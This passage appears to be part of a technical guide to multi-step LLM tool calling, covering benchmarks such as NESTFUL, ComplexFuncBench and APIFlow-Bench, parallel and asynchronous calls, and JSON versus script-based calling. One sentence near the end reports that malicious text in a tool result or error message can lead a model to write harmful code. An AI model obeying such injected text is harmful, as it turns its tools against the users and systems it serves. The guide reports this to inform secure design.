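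A placeholder must name a field in a result the model has not yet received, but the schemas shown so far describe only a function's inputs. A developer who wants the model to plan ahead should therefore describe the outputs too, with their types and units.

### NESTFUL: writing the whole sequence at once

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of planning on 1,861 tasks with executable functions. Of the tasks, 1,415 are maths word problems that need an average of 5.1 calls, drawn from a set of 40 functions. The other 446 need an average of 2.1 calls, drawn from about 880 general Python functions.

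In one task, an artist paints a circle on a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The circle should cover half the poster, and the question asks for its radius. The reference solution has four calls, each with a label that later calls can refer to:

```json
[
  {"name": "square_area", "label": "var_1",
   "arguments": {"arg_0": 3.4}},
  {"name": "divide", "label": "var_2",
   "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_1.result$", "arg_1": 2}},
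  {"name": "divide", "label": "var_3",
   "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_2.result$", "arg_1": "pi"}},
  {"name": "sqrt", "label": "var_4",
   "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_3.result$"}}
]
```

The program replaces each reference with the actual number and arrives at about 1.36 feet. Full-sequence accuracy requires every call to match the reference sequence. The win rate only requires the calls to run and produce the right final answer, so multiplying by 0.5 instead of dividing by 2 still counts as a win. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, matched the full sequence in 28% of tasks and had a win rate of 60%.

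Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, report more recent scores, along with those of their own system, HEART. All of these models saw three worked examples:

| Model | Full sequence correct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 68% |
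| HEART, using Qwen3-8B | 47% | 79% |

The scores for the three newer commercial models look oddly regular. GPT-5.4 leads Claude by exactly one point on all five of the benchmark's measures, whether the models were given one example or three. Independent measurements rarely differ by such a constant amount, so someone else needs to repeat the tests.

Choosing functions is easier than putting them in order and passing results between them, and small models show this most clearly. In tests by Popescu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 0.98 for function names but got only 25% of full sequences right. Basu and colleagues found that models struggled to assign labels and to refer to the right output field. They also note that a chain breaks if one function returns a type that the next does not accept. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), small models rarely passed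 results on by reference. The paper attributes this to their training, which included references to identifiers and addresses but none to computed values.

Some of these errors come from the unfamiliar notation. Basu and colleagues also ran several models in a ReAct loop, which needs no labels. Mixtral 8x22B's win rate rose from 7% to 30% and DeepSeek-V3's from 43% to 46%, but that of Hammer 2.0, a small model trained for function calling, fell from 16% to 7%. These results don't cleanly compare planning with step-by-step calling, because the planning models had one example and the ReAct models none. With three examples, DeepSeek-V3 reached 60% by planning. In the ReAct runs, the models also sometimes did a function's work themselves, which is much easier for arithmetic than for tasks such as booking flights.

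HEART offers better evidence that a plan needs a way back after a failure. It uses Qwen3-8B in several roles: one writes the plan, one fills in arguments, and one checks each result and sends failures back for a new plan. With one example in the prompt, its win rate depended heavily on how many new plans it could make:

| New plans allowed | Full sequence correct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 33% |
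| 1 | 27% | 49% |
| 2 | 42% | 68% |
| 3 | 44% | 75% |
| 5 | 44% | 75% |

Popescu and colleagues measured a win rate of 34.5% for Qwen3-8B on its own, so HEART seems to gain little without re-planning. Re-planning is also safer here than in a travel system, because a failed calculation has no side effects. If a travel system's run fails after buying a ticket, the new plan must take that ticket into account.

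### ComplexFuncBench: tasks from a booking site

The travel tasks in *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the running example. There are 1,000 of them, using 43 Booking.com functions for hotels, flights, attractions, car rentals and taxis. In one, a user wants a tour near their hotel and a taxi an hour after the tour ends. The model has to find the hotel's location, search for tours nearby, choose one that fits and work out the pickup time. A step can contain several calls, and the shortest solution takes an average of 3.26 steps and 5.07 calls.

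The annotators removed anything that would make more than one path correct. For example, if a search for New York returned separate location IDs for downtown and the airport, they kept only one. This makes scoring fairer but removes a choice the model would have to make on the real site. A call counts as correct if it matches the reference call, if it returns the same result, or if GPT-4o judges that it means the same thing.

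| Model | Calls correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 60.5% |
| GLM-4-Long | 76.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.3% | 40.1% |

These are all 2024 models. The newer scores in the previous section come from a version that tests one call at a time, so they don't show how many whole tasks a current model would complete.

Wrong values caused most of the errors, even in the strongest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the wrong `token`, a long code that identifies an item such as a flight, and both Claude and GPT-4o often copied the wrong `slug`, a text identifier for an attraction. Filters were also difficult because, to find hotels with a pool, for example, the model must first call a function that returns the filter codes, and only the parameter's description mentions this dependency.

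### Longer chains

Three recent benchmarks show accuracy falling as tasks get longer, but by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Models | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuncBenchGen | GPT-5 | 72.5% with 5 functions | 15.0% with 20 functions |
| DynamicMCPBench | average of 24 | 39% with 1–2 functions | 13% with 5 or more |
| APIFlow-Bench | average of 19 | 93% with 1 subtask | 74% with 20 subtasks |

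*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced FuncBenchGen, a deliberately hard test. A program generates a hidden dependency graph and gives the functions meaningless names such as `func_yep`, so the model can connect them only by matching the types of their inputs and outputs. A call with a wrong value returns a random wrong number instead of an error. Real functions usually have informative names and often report bad inputs, so ordinary work is easier than the low scores suggest.

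The depth of the graph mattered as much as the number of calls. On tasks that required 10 functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% when nine of the functions fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when the longest path had four to eight links. In NESTFUL, by contrast, the models did markedly worse when a call needed two earlier results instead of one. Those models were older and had to write the whole sequence of calls before seeing any result.

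*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports figures from live MCP servers. Its hardest tasks also involve choosing between servers, so length may not explain the whole fall.

*APIFlow-Bench* is the most useful of the three for judging current models on realistic work. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) generated 13 simulated systems with 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. Each task starts with a failed call. In one example, a nightly data request fails because an access token has expired, and the model has to refresh the token, fetch the latest reading and report it with its reference number. To pass, a run must leave the system in the right state and return the right answer.

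No model passed 18 of the chains. In these, the scoring program checks intermediate steps that the instructions do not mention, though a reference solution exists. The average of 74% excludes these chains, and including them lowers it to 61%. Two of the eleven full-length chains are among them, so the table gives scores for the other nine:

| Model | Single subtasks | Nine chains of 20 subtasks |
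|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.5% | 73.3% |

With only nine chains and five attempts at each, the models' ranking could easily be due to chance. Only some subtasks need a result from an earlier one, and successful runs of 20 subtasks typically took about 14 calls. This helps explain why the average falls much less than it would if every subtask were a separate chance to fail.

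The number of calls a model makes can be a misleading measure of how long a chain it can handle. In *ToolMATH* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy stayed near the maximum at every chain length observed for it, but it tended to solve problems directly instead of making long chains of calls. A fair comparison has to group tasks by the number of calls they require, as the table of benchmarks does. Long chains are even harder when functions are unreliable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests models on such functions, and the accuracy of its best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, fell from 57.7% to 46.2% as tasks needed more functions.

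### How ordering errors appear in a log

A log that records every call, argument and result in sequence is enough to find most ordering errors:

| Error | In the travel example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | The model books without searching | A `flight_id` that is in no earlier result |
| Wrong order | It books first and searches afterwards | Both calls, with the search too late to supply the ID |
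| Stale value | The user changes the date, but the model books from the first search | An ID from an old result, although a newer one exists |
| Repeated call | It books the same flight twice | Two identical calls with no reason for the second |
| Stopping early | It never checks the weather in Lisbon | A final answer with no error before it, but a call missing |

Maekawa and colleagues classified errors automatically in this way. For every model, at least two thirds of the faulty calls used a value that the model had not yet obtained, because it had skipped a function or called it too late. Nearly all the rest used a wrong value when the model had already obtained the right one. In one run, GPT-5 got the right number from its fifth call, but its ninth call used a number from an irrelevant function instead. Few calls had the wrong function name or the wrong number of arguments, so a schema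 check would have caught almost none of these errors.

They also tested a simple remedy, in which every function result repeats all the values found so far. On tasks with five required functions, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%, but it did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In the travel system, the program could add a line such as "Current search: 3 March; cheapest flight: 0412; fare: 164 euros" to each result. If the user changes the date, the program should delete the old flight from this line, or the line will supply a stale value.

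In *PARL-MT*, Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025) blame repeated calls and omitted steps on models losing track of their progress. They train a model to write, before each call, a short summary of what it has done and a plan for what remains. To check the summaries in the training data, they give each one, without the conversation, to a copy of the model and keep the summary only if the copy can work out the correct next call. A developer could use the same test on any summary that replaces an old conversation.

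Repeating a call is sometimes justified, such as when checking a flight's status an hour later or retrying a search that timed out. The log needs timestamps and error messages to show whether a repeat was justified. An unnecessary repeat of a search only wastes time, but repeating a booking may buy a second ticket.

Stopping early is harder to spot because the last message may read like a complete answer. It accounted for 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on ComplexFuncBench and 21.0% of GPT-4o's. On FuncBenchGen's tasks with 20 required functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.3 calls in the runs it failed, while GPT-5 averaged 23.7, more than the task required. A program can catch an early stop by comparing the finished calls with a list of what the user asked for.

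A model can make all the necessary calls and still return a wrong answer. Of the 219 failed runs on APIFlow-Bench's nine full-length chains, 169 left the system in the right state but returned an answer with a wrong, missing or undeclared value. Nearly all of these came from two of the simulated systems, so the problem may depend on the kind of task. In the travel example, the airline would have issued the right ticket, but the user might receive the wrong booking reference. A developer would find this error only by comparing the final message with the results in the log.

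## Issuing several calls at once

Calls that would give the same results in any order can usually run at the same time. They have to pass a test with two conditions: no call needs another's result, and no call changes data that another one reads. Let *R*(*c*) be the data that call *c* reads and *W*(*c*) the data it changes. The second condition for two calls *a* and *b* is then

*W*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*) = ∅ and *W*(*b*) ∩ *R*(*a*) = ∅.

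If both calls change the same data, *W*(*a*) ∩ *W*(*b*) must be empty too, or the final value depends on which call finishes last.

| Pair of calls | Needs the other's result? | Changes what the other reads? | Run together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search and a weather check | No | No | Yes |
| The two weather checks | No | No | Yes |
| Flight search and booking | Yes, the `flight_id` and the fare | Possibly, the seats left | No |
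| Booking and `get_budget` | No | Yes, the balance | No |

### How much time it saves

Suppose each model step takes 1.5 seconds, the flight search 2.0 seconds and each weather check 0.6 seconds:

| Procedure | Model | Functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate steps | 3 × 1.5 | 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 7.7 s |
| One step, functions run one after another | 1.5 | 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 4.7 s |
| One step, functions run together | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 s |

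Having two fewer model steps saves 3.0 of the 4.2 seconds, and running the functions at the same time saves only 1.2. A program that receives three calls at once but runs them one by one still gets most of the benefit. The 3.5-second total is slightly too low, since writing three calls takes longer than writing one. All three totals leave out the step in which the model reads the results.

Issuing *n* calls at once reduces the time from *nm* + Σ*t*ᵢ to *m* + max *t*ᵢ, where *m* is the time per model step and *t*ᵢ is the time function *i* takes. The model still has to wait for the slowest function. If the flight search took 20 seconds, parallel calls would still save 4.2 seconds, but that would be 16% of the total instead of 55%.

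Fewer steps also mean fewer tokens, because the model processes its whole input again at every step. With the earlier catalogue of 300 functions, two fewer steps save 570,000 input tokens before any caching.

### Identifiers, results and settings

The model writes all three calls in one output, each with its own identifier. The weather checks finish first, so the results might come back in this order:

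```json
[
  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_02",
   "output": "Oslo: 1 degree, snow"},
  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_03",
   "output": "Lisbon: 17 degrees, light rain"},
  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_01",
   "output": "0412: 164 euros; 0377: 210 euros"}
]
```

The identifiers make the order of the results irrelevant. Google states that programs can return results in any order, but later in the same guide it asks for the original order. Sorting the results into the original order before sending them satisfies both instructions. OpenAI recommends writing the program as if every output might contain several calls. A program that reads only the first call would drop the rest.

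Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* requires the results of parallel calls to be sent together in a single message, before any text. The most common mistake is sending each result in its own message, which leads Claude to make fewer parallel calls later in the conversation. A developer can check whether Claude is making parallel calls by dividing the number of calls by the number of outputs that contain at least one, which should give an average above 1.

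Recent models usually group calls without prompting. If a model doesn't, the developer can instruct it to make independent calls simultaneously. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) describes another workaround, an extra function whose only argument is a list of calls to the other functions.

Both companies also let developers turn parallel calls off:

- **OpenAI:** `parallel_tool_calls: false` limits each output to one call or none.
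- **Anthropic:** `disable_parallel_tool_use: true`, placed inside `tool_choice`, does the same when the model is free to answer in prose. If `tool_choice` forces a call, the model makes exactly one, but the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, don't support forced calls.

The setting has to be included in the request that produces the calls. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, developers who think Claude is ignoring the setting have often set it too late.

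### LLMCompiler: starting each call when its inputs are ready

With ordinary parallel calls, the model waits for every result before it writes the next call. A slow weather service would therefore delay the booking, which doesn't need the forecast. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, removed this delay with a system called LLMCompiler. In one of their examples, a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's:

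1. A planner, which is a language model, writes two searches, `$1` and `$2`, and a calculation that uses both results. The plan uses placeholders, as in ReWOO.
2. A fetching unit, which is ordinary code, sends out both searches at once. It holds the calculation until they return, then replaces the placeholders with the real values.
3. An executor runs whatever it receives, with independent calls running at the same time.

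The planner can also send out each call as soon as it writes it, which made one benchmark up to 1.3 times faster. If the next calls depend on the results, the program sends the results back to the planner for a new plan.

Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, which makes one call per step, and with the parallel calls that OpenAI had just introduced. These are the results with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first two benchmarks and GPT-4 Turbo on the third:

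| Benchmark | ReAct | OpenAI parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, two searches | 7.1 s, 62.5% correct | 4.4 s, 62.1% | 4.0 s, 62.0% |
| Movie recommendation, eight searches | 20.5 s, 72.5% | 7.4 s, 77.0% | 5.5 s, 77.1% |
| ParallelQA, searches then calculations | 35.9 s, 89.1% | 19.3 s, 87.3% | 16.7 s, 89.4% |

Most of the speedup came from issuing calls together, which OpenAI's parallel calling feature already did. LLMCompiler was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as that feature. The difference in cost was larger. Answering 1,000 ParallelQA questions cost $480 with ReAct, $260 with OpenAI's parallel calls and $103 with LLMCompiler. Part of that saving comes from shorter examples in the planner's prompt rather than from better scheduling.

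The accuracy gains arise mostly because ReAct tends to repeat calls and stop early. The largest gain was about nine points, with the open model LLaMA-2 70B on ParallelQA, where ReAct repeated calls in roughly a fifth of the examples. A model that did not make these errors would gain less.

Parallel calls can also make a search more thorough instead of faster. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 took 26.7 seconds per task, compared with 19.9 for ReAct. But it opened all ten products that a search returned, while ReAct tended to choose one too early. LLMCompiler's success rate was 55.6%, compared with 35.2% for ReAct.

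### Writing the next call while functions run

LLMCompiler needs a plan in advance. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents AsyncFC, which keeps the usual step-by-step exchange but doesn't make the model wait for each result. As soon as the model writes a call, the program returns a placeholder, called a future, as if it were the result. The model can then write other calls, and can use the future as an argument in them. The program adds real results to the model's input as they arrive. If the model needs a real result before it can continue, it calls `await_future`, as it would have to before comparing fares in the travel example.

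AsyncFC applies the independence test automatically, using labels that developers attach to each function to show what data it reads and changes. If `book_flight` changes the travel budget and `get_budget` reads it, AsyncFC runs the calls in the order the model wrote them. AsyncFC treats a function without labels as reading and changing everything, so that function never runs at the same time as another, although the model can still write while the function runs.

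Writing labels by hand is tedious, so Feng and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 do it. Across 1,812 pairs of functions, it missed about 21% of the real conflicts. The missed conflicts didn't lower accuracy in their test, but a person should still check the labels on any function that spends money.

The greatest possible speedup over making and running one call at a time is

*R* = (*T*model + *T*functions) / max(*T*model, *T*path),

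where *T*path is the running time of the longest chain of dependent calls. For a model that can make only one call per step, the three travel calls give 7.7 / max(4.5, 2.0), or about 1.7. In practice, the last weather check can't start until 4.5 seconds have passed, so the results would all be in after 5.1 seconds. That is slower than the 3.5 seconds for ordinary parallel calls. AsyncFC is more useful when functions are slow and the model has other work to do in the meantime.

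The most convincing test had GPT-5.6 Sol try to fix 300 software bugs and used real running times. Running calls from the same output in parallel made the original agent only 1.04 times faster, while AsyncFC made it 1.40 times faster. The share of bugs fixed hardly changed, at 79.0% and 79.3%. On web searches with GPT-4o, the speedup was 1.26 times, but the test covered only about 30 workloads, each made by joining two tasks to create more independent work.

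Hiding the delay from the model seems to be important to the design. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and told them when a result was not ready, so that they could switch to another task. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed every task correctly in 38% of cases under a strict measure that required its calls to match a reference sequence. It left the simulated systems in the right state 65% of the time. Weaker models often continued a task before its result arrived, sometimes inventing arguments based on what they assumed the result would be. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may cope better.

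### What goes wrong, and when to run calls in sequence

Running calls in sequence can mean two things. The program can run a group of calls in order, or the developer can limit the model to one call per step so that it reads each result before writing the next call. They solve different problems:

| Failure | Travel example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped item | The user lists 12 cities and the model checks 11 | Count the calls and request the missing one |
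| Duplicated call | Two identical bookings | Remove the copy before running anything |
| Guessed argument | A booking in the same output as the search, with an invented `flight_id` | One call per step, or reject the booking |
| Conflicting writes | Two bookings paid from one budget | Run them in order |
| One call fails | The Oslo forecast times out | Keep the other results, and stop only the calls that depend on the failed one |

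**Dropped items** are mainly a problem for small models. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model passed only 1 of 30 parallel tasks on the Berkeley benchmark, almost always because it wrote one call where two were needed. Fine-tuning data also matter. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, the share of tasks with the wrong number of calls, usually too few, ranged from 5.5% to 36% depending on the dataset.

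Large models can usually handle long lists of calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested 14 commercial models on 32 tasks that each required 7 to 48 calls. Ten models made every call in every task, while GPT-5 did so in only 72% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the ten, started dropping calls when the list reached around 70. To avoid dropped calls, a developer can split a long list into shorter ones. Making one call per step would be slow, and small models may not finish that way. In *RecToolBench* (2026), a test of recommendation tasks, they mostly made independent calls one at a time until they ran out of steps.

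One version of GPT-4.1 nano duplicates calls often enough that OpenAI recommends turning off parallel calls for it. If a model requests the same weather check twice, the program can run the function once and return the result under both identifiers. Two identical bookings for the same passenger are almost certainly a mistake, and running them one after the other would still buy two tickets.

**Guessed arguments** are harder to prevent by scheduling. If the model wrote the search and the booking together and made up the `flight_id`, running the search first doesn't correct the booking. The program should reject the booking with an error, so that the model can rewrite it after reading the search result. Anthropic also suggests instructing the model to group only independent calls. Limiting the model to one call per step lets it read the search result before booking, but doesn't force it to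 search. In *CostBench* (2025), a planning benchmark, most failed calls required inputs that did not exist yet.

**Conflicting writes** are the clearest reason to run calls in order. Suppose the travel budget is 300 euros and the model books an outbound and a return flight at 164 euros each. If both bookings check the balance at the same moment, both go through and spend 328 euros. If they run in order, the second fails because only 136 euros are left. Anthropic leaves the order to the developer, but advises that functions with side effects or shared data might be better run in sequence. It requires this for its functions that operate a computer or browser, and the program must also stop at the first failure, since a click may depend on the page that the previous click opened.

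A simple rule is to run reads together and writes one at a time. The program must also avoid running a write at the same time as a read of the same data, or the budget check could return an old balance. *Agentao* (2026) describes a different rule, under which a program runs independent calls together but never runs two calls to the same function at once. In the travel example this adds no time, because two weather checks in a row take 1.2 seconds, less than the 2.0 seconds the search takes. But that rule alone would let `book_flight` and `get_budget` run at the same time, because they are different functions, even though they use the same balance.

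**When one call fails**, the program should still return a result for every identifier. If the Oslo forecast times out, the model receives the flights, the Lisbon forecast and an error, and can retry only the failed call. AsyncFC cancels any call that depends on the failed one and lets the others finish. For each call it didn't run, the program should return an error that gives the reason, so that the model doesn't assume the call succeeded.

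A booking that times out may still have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the action took effect before trying again. If the outbound booking succeeds but the return fails, the program may have to cancel the outbound one. When one purchase is useless without another, the developer should run them one at a time, starting with whichever is most likely to fail or easiest to cancel.

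## Writing calls as JSON or as program code

So far the model has written most calls as JSON objects. In programmatic tool calling, it instead writes a short script that makes the calls. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the functions are available as ordinary commands, and the model reads only what the script returns at the end.

Suppose the user has already named the passenger, Anna Berg. In JSON, the travel request starts with one output that contains three calls, shown here without their identifiers:

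```json
[
  {"name": "search_flights", "arguments":
    {"origin": "OSL", "destination": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-03"}},
  {"name": "get_weather", "arguments":
    {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2027-03-03"}},
  {"name": "get_weather", "arguments":
    {"city": "Lisbon", "date": "2027-03-03"}}
]
```

The model reads the three results, compares the fares and writes the booking in a second output:

```json
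{"name": "book_flight", "arguments":
  {"flight_id": "0412", "passenger_name": "Anna Berg"}}
```

As a slightly simplified Python script, all four calls fit into one output:

```python
day = "2027-03-03"
flights, oslo, lisbon = await gather(
    search_flights("OSL", "LIS", day),
    get_weather("Oslo", day),
    get_weather("Lisbon", day))

best = min(flights, key=lambda f: f["price"])
booking = None
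if best["price"] < 200:
    booking = await book_flight(best["flight_id"], "Anna Berg")

print(best, oslo, lisbon, booking)
```

`gather` runs the three independent calls together, `min` finds the cheapest flight, and the `if` line applies the user's limit. The variable `best` passes the flight's ID to the booking call, as a placeholder would in a plan. Including the final answer, the JSON version takes three model outputs and the script takes two.

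Code saves more tokens as the amount of data grows. If the user wanted the cheapest day to fly in March, the model could write 31 searches in JSON. At 2,000 tokens per result, this would add 62,000 tokens to its input, where they would stay for the rest of the conversation. A script could run the same searches in a loop and print one line with the cheapest day.

But the model has to write the price check before the search returns any prices. If the prices are in cents, as in the untidy result shown earlier, the script compares 16,400 with 200 and books nothing, without raising an error. If the search finds no flights, `min` fails and the model has to write a new script. With JSON calls, the model would receive the unit or the empty list before writing the next call, and could adapt. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* both advise developers to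 describe what each function returns, and OpenAI provides an `output_schema` field for this.

### The case for code

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for code with a system called CodeAct. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically required several functions. Each model could write its actions as Python, JSON or plain text. The best model, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 steps on average with code and 7.6 with JSON. Some of this difference in steps reflects the higher success rate, because a run ended as soon as the model gave the right answer.

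Code had the highest or joint highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but weak models gained little. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, argue that code works better partly because models have learned from code in millions of open-source projects, but only from a small, contrived set of function calls. They also point out that with ordinary calls, a model often reads a long result just to copy part of it into the next call. Their post isn't a neutral source, because it introduced Cloudflare's version of the technique and promoted the company's own sandboxes.

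Anthropic's own measurements show that the benefit depends on the work:

| Workload | Effect of adding programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|
| Project management with 75 functions | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, scores 11% higher on average |
| Customer service, with one or two calls per turn in sequence | Same scores, about 8% higher cost |

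In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT models on ten MCP servers. Ordinary calling often took dozens of steps, while most tasks needed only one script. On average, scripts used fewer tokens and less time, and their results were mostly of similar quality. Scripts did worse on some tasks involving three servers, typically because the model left out a condition it might have noticed when working step by step. Scripts suited calculations and unit conversions, while ordinary calls sometimes did better at open-ended reading on Wikipedia or Reddit.

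Code can also keep a large catalogue of functions out of the model's input. In Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, scripts can search for functions and load only the descriptions they need. Another post on *Code Mode* describes an MCP server that gives access to Cloudflare's entire API through two functions, `search()` and `execute()`, in about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare's documentation still labels the technique experimental.

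### The case for JSON

The calling program needs only a parser to read a JSON call, and can check the call before running it. Running a script also requires a sandbox, because the model could write almost anything in it.

Some systems still let the calling program check each call that a script makes. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, the company hosts the sandbox, and the script pauses whenever it reaches one of the developer's functions. The calling program then receives an ordinary call, with a `caller` field that identifies the script, and returns the result to the script instead of the model. However, Anthropic doesn't support strict schemas for functions called from scripts, and the developer can't force a script to call a particular function. Scripts that run on the developer's own machine, with the functions built in, don't pause for checks unless the developer adds that step.

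Pausing a script for a person's approval is difficult. In Anthropic's system, a call fails if no result arrives within about four minutes, and Claude typically tries it again. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system that can wait much longer. It stops the script and, after approval, reruns it from the start, using recorded results for the calls that already finished. This works only if the calls arrive in the same order both times. If `book_flight` needed approval, the travel script could fail because `gather` might send the search and weather calls in a different order on the second run. Cloudflare therefore advises making calls one at a time in any script that might pause.

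Scripts also make it easy to repeat an action by mistake. A loop that retries after every timeout could buy a ticket twice. Wang (2026) warns against such blind retries in *Callability Is Not Operability*. OpenAI recommends ordinary calls by default for writes and anything that needs approval. Scripts add security risks too. Felendler and colleagues showed that malicious text in a result or error message could lead a model to write harmful code, even if the script never escapes its sandbox.

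JSON is often the safer choice for weaker models, but training can change that. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on MCP-Universe. Qwen3-8B solved 9.9% of the tasks with its standard setup, 20.9% with CodeAct, and 33.3% after fine-tuning on scripts that combine several calls. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 15.7%, 25.5% and 35.3%.

### A direct comparison on 14 models

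*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, published in August 2026, compares the two formats on 309 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark. For JSON, the models wrote ordinary calls. For code, they received the functions as Python definitions and wrote one script, and the scorer checked which functions it called and with what arguments. Three smaller tests covered chains of 2 to 20 calls, groups of 7 to 48 independent calls, and tasks where the model had 128 schemas in its input. These are the percentages of correct tasks, with JSON first and code second:

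| Model | Benchmark (309 tasks) | Chains (52) | Independent calls (32) | 128 schemas (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 → 86 | 88 → 73 | 100 → 100 | 87 → 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 → 88 | 90 → 88 | 100 → 100 | 94 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 → 87 | 90 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 87 → 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 → 85 | 81 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 84 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 → 86 | 81 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 87 |
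| GPT-4o | 82 → 55 | 92 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 → 62 | 98 → 40 | 97 → 91 | 81 → 65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67 → 68 | 69 → 81 | 78 → 88 | 65 → 71 |
| GPT-5 | 72 → 76 | 92 → 92 | 72 → 97 | 74 → 77 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79 → 55 | 77 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 87 → 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 → 82 | 94 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 77 → 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76 → 80 | 83 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 → 83 | 96 → 90 | 97 → 100 | 71 → 81 |
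| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 → 84 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 71 → 81 |
| **Average** | 78.6 → 77.0 | 87.9 → 85.3 | 96.0 → 98.2 | 81.3 → 78.1 |

On the benchmark, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 19.7 to 26.9 points lower with code because they wrote the characters `\n` instead of real line breaks, and Python rejected any script longer than one line. Because of these three models, code's overall average is lower than JSON's. Among the other eleven, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

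GPT-5.4 mini has this fault even though it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which don't. This counts against the paper's conclusion that success with code depends on a model's generation. The fault may be easy to fix. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini made every call in the test of independent calls and did fairly well on chains, so they can write working scripts. The prompt asked for the script inside a shell command, where line breaks are easy to get wrong. As with the parser problems described earlier, a developer should read some raw output before deciding that a model can't write code.

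Code scored lower than JSON in the benchmark's parallel categories, although scripts should be good at making several calls. Its average was 14.1 points lower in the two main parallel categories (71.4%, compared with 85.5% for JSON) and 9.3 points lower in the two drawn from real user requests. The line-break fault could explain nearly all of this. The three affected models got about 219 fewer tasks right with code than with JSON across the whole benchmark, while all 14 models together got about 220 fewer right in the four parallel categories. This explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the paper, which reports category scores only as averages over all the models.

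Code's only large gain, about 10 points, came on real user requests that need a single call chosen from several functions. Loops and variables don't help with a single call, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps the way the two prompts presented the functions.

### What the smaller tests can show

The functions in this study were stubs, which return the arguments they receive instead of a real result. In one task, the model must find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The paper's sample script calls the circumference function but ignores its output and calculates 2π × 7 itself. No model could calculate a `flight_id` itself, so the test doesn't measure how well scripts pass real results between calls.

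The scores are also mixed, with six models scoring higher with code, seven lower and one the same. The paper reports an 18.8-point lead for code on chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten of the 52 tasks had 13 or more calls. With only 52 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around an overall score of 81% is about 11 points either way.

The time savings are more likely to hold for real functions, because a script avoids a model step between calls. For 13 of the 14 models, code took 32% to 96% as long as JSON. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it produced much more reasoning.

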